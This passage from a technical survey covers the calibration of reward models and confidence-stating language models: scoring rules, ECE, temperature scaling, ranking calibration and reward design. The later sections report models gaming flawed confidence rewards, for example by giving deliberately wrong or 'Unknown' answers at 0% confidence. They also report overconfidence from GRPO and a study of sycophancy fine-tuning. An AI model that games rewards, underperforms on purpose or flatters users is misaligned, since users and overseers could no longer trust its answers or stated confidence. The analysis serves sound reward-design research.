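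The explanation also fits reward models less well because their structure limits how their scores can be adjusted. An adjustment replaces each score difference v with some g(v), but the adjusted values must still be differences between the scores of individual responses. If response A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then g(2) must equal 2g(1). When scores can take any value, the only continuous g that meets every such condition is multiplication by a constant. Extra layers on a reward model can therefore correct its overall scale, but not, for example, overconfidence that appears only at large score differences. A model that takes both responses as input doesn't have this restriction.

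### Splitting the loss in two

The adjustment argument also divides the expected loss into two parts. Let c be the frequency with which the event happens among all cases given the same prediction p. Then

expected loss = average of [L(p, c) − H(c)] + average of H(c),

where L(p, c) is the expected loss for stating p when the true probability is c, and H is the loss's generalised entropy. The first average is the calibration error, and it is the regret from stating p instead of c. The second is the refinement error, which remains even after the best possible adjustment. It is low when the model's predictions separate cases that usually win from cases that usually lose.

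Suppose a reward model's predictions fall into three groups of 100 pairs. It gives its favoured response a 60% chance of winning in the first group, 80% in the second and 95% in the third. The favoured responses actually win 58%, 70% and 82% of the time. The average log loss is 0.634, of which 0.046 is calibration error and 0.588 is refinement error.

In the length example, the model's 60% is calibrated, so all of its log loss is refinement error. As calculated earlier, this loss is 0.062 above the lowest attainable with a separate prediction for each kind of pair. The excess is called the grouping loss because it comes from giving both kinds the same prediction. Adjusting the output cannot remove it, because any adjustment would change both predictions in the same way.

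### Expected calibration error

Published measurements mostly use the expected calibration error (ECE). The usual procedure sorts predictions into bins, finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the example with three groups, the differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.13, so the ECE is 0.083.

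With few cases per bin, chance alone produces a sizeable ECE. Even if the three groups came from a perfectly calibrated model, the observed frequencies would differ from the true ones, and the ECE would average about 0.036, or about 0.011 with 1,000 pairs per group. A difference in ECE between two models on a small test set may therefore be due to chance.

Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose half the pairs in a bin have a prediction of 62% and a true frequency of 72%, while the other half have a prediction of 68% and a true frequency of 58%. The average prediction and the average true frequency are both 65%, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE even though every prediction is wrong by ten points.

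Removing the bins and grouping only identical predictions creates a different problem, because a tiny change in the predictions can then change the ECE a lot. A model that always states 50%, on data where half the cases are positive, has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 50.1% on every positive case and 49.9% on every negative one, its ECE jumps to 0.499, even though its predictions are now more informative. The smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.0005, because its weights can't differ much between 49.9% and 50.1%.

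The ECE also does not measure refinement. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts a probability of 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the order of the responses is random. A proper loss on held-out labels penalises such a model, so it is best to report both.

Calibration can be measured with only one label per pair if the labels come from random annotators, because the share of wins in a bin estimates the average preference probability of the pairs in it. Benchmark labels usually mark one response as correct instead, often after checks by experts or by another model. If a benchmark records the majority choice on pairs with η = 0.7, a reward model that assigns the true probability of 70% will be right every time and appear underconfident by 30 points. A low ECE on such a benchmark shows that the model's confidence matches its chance of picking the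 official answer, not the proportion of people who agree with its choice.

### Temperature scaling and its relatives

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant T chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. In the example, the best T is about 1.83.

| Stated probability | Observed frequency | Difference | Probability with T = 1.83 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
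| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.555 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.681 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.833 | 0.013 |

The ECE falls from 0.083 to about 0.02, and the calibration part of the log loss falls from 0.046 to 0.001. The order of the responses and the refinement error stay the same. An ECE of 0.02 is lower than sampling noise alone would produce on 300 new pairs, partly because T was fitted to the same data, so a fair measurement requires pairs that weren't used to fit T.

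Temperature scaling only multiplies the scores by a constant, so the result is still a valid reward model. Scaling helps when training has left the scores too large, as with separable data. It does not improve the logistic regression on x, because training has already found the best multiple.

Temperature scaling can sometimes also correct for a wrong link. With scores from the exponential loss, T = 0.5 recovers the right probability. No single temperature works for the squared loss, as the earlier comparison of a 70% pair with a 90% pair showed. It is better to start with the loss's own formula for converting scores to probabilities, then use temperature scaling if training stopped away from the minimiser.

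Platt scaling adds a constant, giving σ(av + b). For preference pairs in random order, b should be zero, because equal scores have to mean 50%. *WildReward* (2026), a reward model trained on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots, uses Platt scaling to turn the margin between two responses into a confidence. The researchers fitted a and b on half of a benchmark and measured the ECE on the other half. For this fit, the margin has to be the higher score minus the lower one. If it is always the correct response's score minus the incorrect one's, every label is a win and the fit raises b without limit.

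Isotonic regression fits any increasing function instead of a sigmoid. In the example, it would replace the three predictions with exactly 58%, 70% and 82%, for an ECE of zero on those 300 pairs. Because it also fits the noise, it needs more data than temperature scaling. On pairs, the function should also be symmetric, so that the two responses' probabilities add up to one. The adjusted probabilities generally don't correspond to any set of scores for individual responses, so reinforcement learning can't use them as rewards, but they can still help identify doubtful comparisons.

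Another approach averages the predictions of several plausible reward models. Suppose two models that fit the training data equally well give a new pair score differences of 3 and −1. The corresponding probabilities are 95% and 27%, which average to 61%, while the sigmoid of the average score difference is 73%. Averaging probabilities therefore lowers confidence on pairs where the data leave the scores uncertain. Zhou and Biyik (2026) use this approach for simulated control tasks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their method tracks a distribution over a small number of directions in the network's parameter space and updates it after each comparison. They report calibration as good as or better than that of four other Bayesian methods, with much less computation. The tasks involve movement rather than text, so the results may not carry over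 to language models.

#### What a single temperature can't fix

Overconfidence can differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to its preferred response on both factual questions, where that response wins 95% of the time, and questions of taste, where it wins 65% of the time. On an equal mixture of the two, the model is perfectly calibrated, and applying the same adjustment to both would make its overall calibration worse. The *Diverging Preferences* experiments suggest that this happens in practice, since their Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. To correct this, the model must learn to distinguish the two kinds of pair, which would improve its refinement.

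### Stopping on refinement

Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, point out that calibration and refinement errors usually reach their minimums at different times, so the lowest total loss is a compromise between them. They show this for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

Suppose a model has a calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement error of 0.60 after five passes through the data, and that these become 0.05 and 0.57 after ten. Judged by total loss, stopping after five passes is better, at 0.61 rather than 0.62. But recalibrating afterwards can remove most of the calibration error, and it can't reduce the refinement error. Stopping after ten passes and then recalibrating could therefore bring the loss close to 0.57.

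Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature after each pass, choose the pass with the lowest loss after scaling, and recalibrate the chosen model. The loss after scaling estimates the refinement error, and the amount by which scaling lowers the loss estimates the calibration error. A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration, and any that remains after scaling makes the refinement estimate too high and the calibration estimate too low.

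They report that this lowers test loss across several network designs and types of data. They also analyse regularised logistic regression with many inputs, and prove that minimising calibration error takes a different amount of regularisation from minimising refinement error. The method should also suit reward models, because their scores tend to keep increasing after the models have stopped getting better at ordering new pairs.

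Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and others, which found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. If this holds for preference data, a developer who plans to recalibrate should choose a loss for its refinement, and differences between losses in ECE before recalibration matter little.

### Pairs, top choices and full rankings

With more than two responses, a model can be calibrated about some questions and not others. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines several kinds of calibration for models that give a probability to every ranking of m items.

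A model is full-rank calibrated if, among all the prompts for which it predicts the same distribution over rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Sub-k calibration requires the same for the order of any k of the items, so sub-2 calibration concerns pairs. Top-k calibration requires it for the ordered list of the top k items. Each property has a weaker version, called rankwise, that considers one ranking at a time. It groups all prompts for which the model gives that ranking the same probability, even if its predictions for other rankings differ, so errors on different prompts can cancel out.

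Full-rank calibration implies all the other kinds, and each kind implies its own rankwise version. Almost none of the converses hold. Neither pairwise nor top-1 calibration implies the other, and rankwise calibration of complete rankings doesn't imply either one. One exception is top-(m − 1) calibration, which is equivalent to full-rank calibration because the first m − 1 places determine the last.

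The table combines two of their counterexamples for three responses. All six rankings are equally common, and each model makes the same prediction for every prompt.

| | True frequency | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
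| A beats B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A beats C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B beats C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| A comes first | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| B comes first | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C comes first | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |

Model 1 gives the right probabilities for every pair but the wrong probabilities for which response comes first, and Model 2 does the reverse. Neither could be a Plackett-Luce model. In a Plackett-Luce model, equal odds on every pair would mean equal scores, and therefore equal probabilities for all six rankings.

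Exchanging the first two columns gives a case that a reward model could face. Suppose the annotators' rankings follow the Model 1 column, so that most people are divided between the ranking A, B, C and the ranking C, B, A. A reward model trained on pairs gives all three responses the same score, so it correctly predicts an even split on every pair. But it also predicts that a third of annotators rank B first, when only a sixth do. So a reward model can be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still give wrong probabilities for a choice among several responses.

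Thies and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in experiments on ranking data, including people's rankings of films and of German political parties. Separate classifiers for each pair, with Platt scaling, were the best calibrated on pairs, but converting their predictions into a Plackett-Luce model made them poorly calibrated. Models trained directly as Plackett-Luce models were also generally poorly calibrated, as were Mallows models, which give lower probability to rankings further from a central one.

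The ECE becomes less informative as rankings get longer. Fifteen films have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings, so nearly all predicted probabilities are close to zero, and so are their differences from the observed frequencies. Thies and colleagues suggest starting with pairs. If the ECE for pairs is above 0.1, the model can't be calibrated on longer rankings either. If it is acceptable, one can go on to three items. They also propose replacing the absolute difference with a relative measure, such as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

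### What measurements on reward models show

Thies and colleagues also examined the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test item has a prompt and four responses, one of which is correct. They left out two models trained with quantile regression and the Ties category, whose items can have several correct responses. They used the Plackett-Luce model to convert the four responses' scores into probabilities of being the best, then pooled the probabilities for all four positions and computed the ECE with ten bins of equal width.

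Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two categories because one small error makes a response wrong.

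Some of the relationship between ECE and accuracy follows from how the ECE is calculated. Suppose a model always gives one of the four responses a probability of nearly 100%, and that response is correct with frequency a. Its top predictions, a quarter of the total, are too high by 1 − a, and the other three quarters are too low by (1 − a)/3. The ECE is therefore (1 − a)/2, which is 0.10 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 90% of the time. Among very confident models, ranking by ECE is therefore the same as ranking by accuracy. But a model that gives every response 25% has an ECE of zero and is no more accurate than guessing.

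The formula in the paper's appendix converts rewards to probabilities by dividing each reward by the sum of the four rewards. This is right for Plackett-Luce weights, which are positive, but Bradley-Terry scores are the logarithms of those weights and have to be exponentiated first. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the top response has a probability of 64% after exponentiation, but 50% without it. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiment included the exponentiation.

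*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* measures calibration on the original RewardBench. It groups its model's ratings into bad, normal and good, and compares them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | 96.3% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.7% |
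| With region flooding tuning | 90.9% | 5.2% | 96.1% |

They conclude that region flooding tuning prevents overconfidence, but the last column suggests another explanation. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the tuned model is about as confident as the untrained one, and its ECE is lower because it is right more often. The tuning also uses the same three categories as the test. These results therefore don't show how well the model's probabilities for a pair of responses match the share of annotators who prefer each one.

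### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

If 70% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, recalibration can make a single reward model predict that 70%, but reinforcement learning still produces one language model from it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training several weighted reward functions, so that the total weight of the functions that score a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In this example, functions with 70% of the weight should score the first response higher. A developer then trains a separate language model with each function, and can show users answers from all of them, let users choose one, or pick one at random for each request.

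The error is the average squared difference, across pairs, between the weight on functions that prefer a response and the share of annotators who prefer it. This measure is stricter than the calibration discussed so far. Suppose one function always prefers the longer response and has 60% of the weight, while another prefers the shorter and has 40%. In the length example, these functions together give the longer response a 60% probability. That probability is calibrated in the ordinary sense, but the average squared error is 0.03 because no pair has a preference probability of 60%.

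An ensemble can represent preferences that no single set of scores can. For example, three equally weighted functions, one for each group of annotators, reproduce the earlier cycle exactly. Finding an exact match is NP-hard in general, even for one prompt with known shares, but an approximate match needs few functions. If each of k functions copied the preferences of one random annotator, the expected squared error on a pair would be η(1 − η)/k, which is at most 0.01 when k = 25. The paper proves that the number of functions needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

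It also proves that one can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population and keep the ensemble approximately calibrated. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. A function counts as an outlier only if its disagreement rate is more than β times the lowest attainable rate, plus a small allowance. Outliers can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. If even the best function disagrees with 30% of labels, β must be below 3.3 for any function to count as an outlier, and the limit on the outliers' weight is then above 40%.

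The true shares are unknown, so the method has to train on votes. With n annotators, the measured squared error on a pair is too high by η(1 − η)/n on average, which is 0.07 on the 70% pair with three votes. This excess is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best on average, but it makes a good ensemble look worse than it is.

In practice, the method adds one reward model at a time, training each on the current ensemble's remaining error, and then adjusts the weights. In experiments, the ensembles had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward function. But that comparison used only which response each function prefers, so a single function could predict only 0% or 100% for each pair, which gives an error of at least 0.09 on a pair where one response is preferred 70% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry model, which passes the score difference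 through a sigmoid, could have zero error on that pair. The experiments therefore don't show that the ensemble's probabilities are better than those of a well-calibrated reward model. The ensemble's advantage is that it provides several consistent sets of preferences for training language models.

Matching the votes on every pair also doesn't identify the groups of annotators who cast them. When all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common, annotators split evenly on every pair. Two equally weighted functions, one ranking A, B, C and the other C, B, A, match these votes perfectly, but neither of the resulting language models would favour B, the first choice of a third of the annotators.

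## Scoring rules as rewards for models that state a probability

The models discussed so far calculate a probability from a score, so training can use the gradient of the loss with respect to that score. A language model can also write the probability out, for example by ending a comparison of two responses with "70%". The loss then depends on which words the model wrote, and these don't change smoothly with the model's parameters, so the loss can't be differentiated through them.

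Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model writes several replies to the same prompt. A program extracts the stated probability from each reply and computes a reward with a proper scoring rule. Training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose three replies about the 70% pair state different probabilities, and the reward is one minus the Brier loss.

| Stated probability | Reward if the first response wins | Reward if it loses | Average reward |
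|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

On any single label, one of the extreme replies has the highest reward. Over many labels, the true probability does.

Supervised training on the text of single labels would give a different result. If the target is "100%" whenever the first response wins and "0%" whenever it loses, the best model writes "100%" in 70% of its replies and "0%" in the rest. None of its replies gives the correct probability of 70%, and their expected Brier loss is 0.42, compared with 0.21 for always writing "70%".

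### Judges that state a preference probability

Li and colleagues trained language models to read a pair of responses and write the share of annotators who prefer one of them. Supervised training and reinforcement learning each used 50,000 labels. Supervised training used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the target text contained the share of those ten labels that favored the response. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each.

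The Brier reward was the one in the table above, with zero for any reply that contained no readable probability. The log reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalty finite. The paper proves that, for a flexible enough model, the best policy under either reward always states the true probability in readable form (up to the limits in the log version).

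Most of the annotators were simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced labels while playing randomly chosen personas. The judges therefore learned how the personas' choices split, which may differ from how people's choices split. The table shows results on 1,000 test prompts with ten simulated labels each. Agreement is how often the judge favoured the majority's choice, and ECE is expected calibration error.

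| Method | Gemma 2 9B: squared error | Agreement | ECE | Qwen 2.5 7B: squared error | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, no training | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.182 | 67.2% | 0.185 |
| Word probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Supervised training | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
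| Log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

The Brier reward did best on every measure except calibration on Gemma, where temperature scaling, which fits a single number, had a slightly lower ECE. Li and colleagues suggest that the log reward did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. They credit the advantage over supervised training to the larger variety of prompts, but the two approaches differ in method as well as data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

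Even Gemma, the best judge, is far from accurate on individual pairs. Its squared error is 0.076, of which the sampling noise from ten votes per pair accounts for at most 0.025, leaving at least 0.051. The root-mean-square error of its stated probabilities is therefore between 23 and 28 percentage points.

A judge that reads two responses in order can also give contradictory verdicts when the order changes, unlike a reward model, whose score difference just changes sign. Qwen's written verdicts stayed the same after a swap in 50% of pairs before training and in 90% after training with the Brier reward. The probabilities it stated for the two orders should add up to one, but their sum was still off by 10 points on average, down from 35 before training. The training data included each pair in both orders, which probably helped.

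The only test with human labels used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three annotators each. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were almost equal (0.622 and 0.618). The test measures only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the stated probabilities match how people's judgments are split.

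### Paying for correct answers as well

A judge has no influence over which response the annotators prefer, but a model that answers a question and then states its confidence chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts. If the only reward is a proper score on the confidence, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

The usual reward for training reasoning models has the opposite fault. It is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the stated confidence makes no difference, and a guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

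correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only at q = p, so stating q = p maximizes the expected reward for any answer. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

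Replacing the squared error with the log loss breaks the second incentive. The expected reward for an honest model becomes p minus the entropy at p, which can fall below zero, the reward for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0%. The table also includes RLCR with its squared error doubled.

| Chance of being correct | Correctness minus squared error | Minus log loss | Minus twice the squared error |
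|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With the log loss, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving up than by trying whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. With the doubled squared error, the threshold is 50%. A bounded penalty is therefore not enough by itself, and the reward for correctness must also be large enough relative to the penalty.

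Damani and colleagues tested RLCR by training the Qwen 2.5 7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The last two columns average over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
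|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.37 and was wrong 37% of the time, as one would expect if it stated nearly 100% confidence for every answer. RLCR removed almost all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

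In the third row, Damani and colleagues left the first model unchanged and trained a second model with the ordinary log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. This achieved most of the improvement. RLCR's main advantage seems to be that it needs one model instead of two, though its calibration is also somewhat better. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR is much better calibrated than ordinary training, but its ECE of 0.21 is still large.

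### Which rewards encourage both accuracy and honesty

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a model that states confidence c and receives a reward of f(c) if its answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. They find that such a reward never favours dishonest confidence or a worse answer if and only if it meets two conditions.

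First, there must be a nonnegative weight w(c) such that f rises at the rate (1 − c)w(c) and g falls at the rate c·w(c). This weight is the mixture of decision thresholds that describes every proper loss. Second, f(0) must be at least g(0), so that a correct answer given with 0% confidence gets at least as much reward as a wrong one.

The second condition is enough because it keeps the expected reward from falling as the answer becomes more likely to be correct. When a model honestly states the probability p that its answer is correct, its expected reward is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), and the slope of this expression is f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, the slope is smallest at p = 0. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative for any p.

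When the reward is a fixed bonus for correctness minus a proper loss, the bonus must be at least as large as the loss for stating 0% and being right. In that case the Brier loss is 1, so RLCR only just meets the condition. The doubled Brier loss is 2, and the log loss is infinite. A developer can still use the log loss by keeping stated confidences away from zero and giving the loss a small weight. With a weight of about 0.19, for example, the condition holds for all confidences above 0.5%.

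Tan and colleagues trained three small models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on four groups of questions.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with missing sources, easy | Same, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier or log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
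| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The rewards that fail the second condition caused much of the damage the theory predicts. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on hard questions, where giving up is more often worthwhile. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log version encourages this even when the model has a 60% chance of being right, though some developers would welcome it on hopeless questions.

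The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit this loophole. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, yet its accuracy barely fell under either faulty reward. Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee good training. Another reward, which gives c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, meets them, but the model trained with it reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

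Among the rewards that meet both conditions, the choice of weight w still matters because training stops short of their shared optimum. RLCR's weight is constant, so overstating a probability is penalized as much as understating it by the same amount. A weight that falls with c penalizes overstating less than understating, and one that rises with c does the reverse. The trained models were generally more overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence less, except in one case where many replies had an invalid format.

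### Rewards that push confidence to the extremes

Improper rewards still appear in new proposals. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, studies whether rewarding a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers harms its calibration, and finds a small increase in ECE that could be due to chance. In an appendix, Sahoo suggests preventing such harm by penalising the absolute difference between the model's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0).

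This is the absolute error, which is improper because the expected penalty for any answer more likely to be right than wrong is lowest at a confidence of 100%. Sahoo argues that the penalty is smallest when confidence matches correctness, which is true for each answer separately, but the model has to state its confidence before the answer is graded. The base model in that study answered 55.6% of the test questions correctly. If it had no way to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, it would minimize the expected penalty by stating 100% confidence every time, and its ECE would be 0.44 instead of the measured 0.10. Sahoo didn't test the suggestion, and squaring the gap between confidence and correctness would make the penalty proper.

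An absolute gap does less harm if the target is a frequency. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Ma and others that compares confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly about 70% of the time over many attempts, a confidence near 70% minimises the gap. The gap is still not a proper scoring rule, and it depends on how well the frequency is estimated.

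The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the reward is proper. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, subtracts the average reward of a group of replies from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division causes overconfidence when outcomes are uncertain.

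The three replies in the first table show why. Their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.06 when the first response wins and 0.19 when it loses. Dividing by these numbers enlarges the differences between the replies about 16 times after a win but only about 5 times after a loss. The 30% of labels that penalise overconfidence therefore count for less than they should. After the division, the average results for stating 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 are −0.53, 0.06 and 0.47, so training favours 0.9. When the replies are close together, the division cancels the steepness of the scoring rule, and each win pushes the stated probability up as hard as each loss pushes it down, just as with absolute error.

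Bereket and Leskovec tested this with a log reward on two tasks. The first was artificial, with 20 categories of question, each with a true probability drawn from a uniform distribution. In the second, Qwen3 4B predicted whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | Accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
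| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO learned to state 1% or 99% for every category, whichever was nearer the truth. That should give an ECE of about 0.24, and Bereket and Leskovec measured the same value. Accuracy was unaffected, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Leave-one-out compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the others, and proximal policy optimisation compares it with a learned prediction of the reward. As tested, neither divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

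Preference labels are uncertain in this way. Li and colleagues trained their judges with GRPO, so if they kept the division, it may explain some of the remaining calibration error.

### Direct minimisation against policy gradients

When a model calculates its probabilities instead of writing them as text, a developer can either minimise a proper loss directly or use it as a reward. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) compares the two on biomedical questions with fixed options, such as whether an abstract supports a claim. The study mainly tests whether text encoders trained for search are good starting points for answering such questions, but it also examines a published training recipe that adds a reward term to the ordinary log loss. The recipe makes four copies of the model's scores with random noise added, rewards each copy's prediction using proper scoring rules, and moves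 the scores towards the copies with above-average rewards.

Deka trained the same encoder with each method, using two designs for the part that produces the scores. One reads the text and the options together, and the other adds a measure of similarity between them. The accuracies below cover eight tasks seen in training and are rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, joint reading | Accuracy, with similarity | ECE after temperature scaling, joint reading |
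|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 70.2 | 68.3 | 0.038 |
| Several proper scores, minimised directly | 70.7 | 68.5 | 0.039 |
| Published recipe | 67.7 | 65.3 | 0.039 |
| Recipe with leave-one-out and no division | 69.2 | 67.8 | 0.037 |

The published recipe was 2.5 to 3 points less accurate than the log loss alone. Before temperature scaling, it had a lower ECE in the design with similarity (0.070 against 0.093), but scaling removed this advantage. The recipe also divides rewards by a standard deviation, but the effect differs from GRPO's because the recipe uses one value for a whole batch of questions. This changes the size of the reward term without weakening the penalties for one outcome in particular. Deka found that the average direction of the reward term was nearly right, but the term was 4 to 15 times too large, so its noise overwhelmed the log loss.

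Removing the division and using leave-one-out recovered most of the lost accuracy, but this only brought the policy gradient close to direct minimisation, which is simpler. The evidence is limited because Deka ran the full comparison on one encoder and didn't tune each method separately. On three tasks held out of training, the published recipe did slightly better than the log loss in both designs.

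Li and colleagues' main experiment doesn't include a preference judge trained with the ordinary log loss. Such a judge could write its reasoning first and then give its verdict as a single word, A or B. The model calculates a probability for that word, so a developer could train this probability on the same 50,000 single labels. Li and colleagues used these word probabilities only without further training, or with one fitted temperature. Until someone trains them directly, it remains unclear how much of the improvement from the Brier reward requires reinforcement learning and how much comes from the 50,000 labelled pairs.
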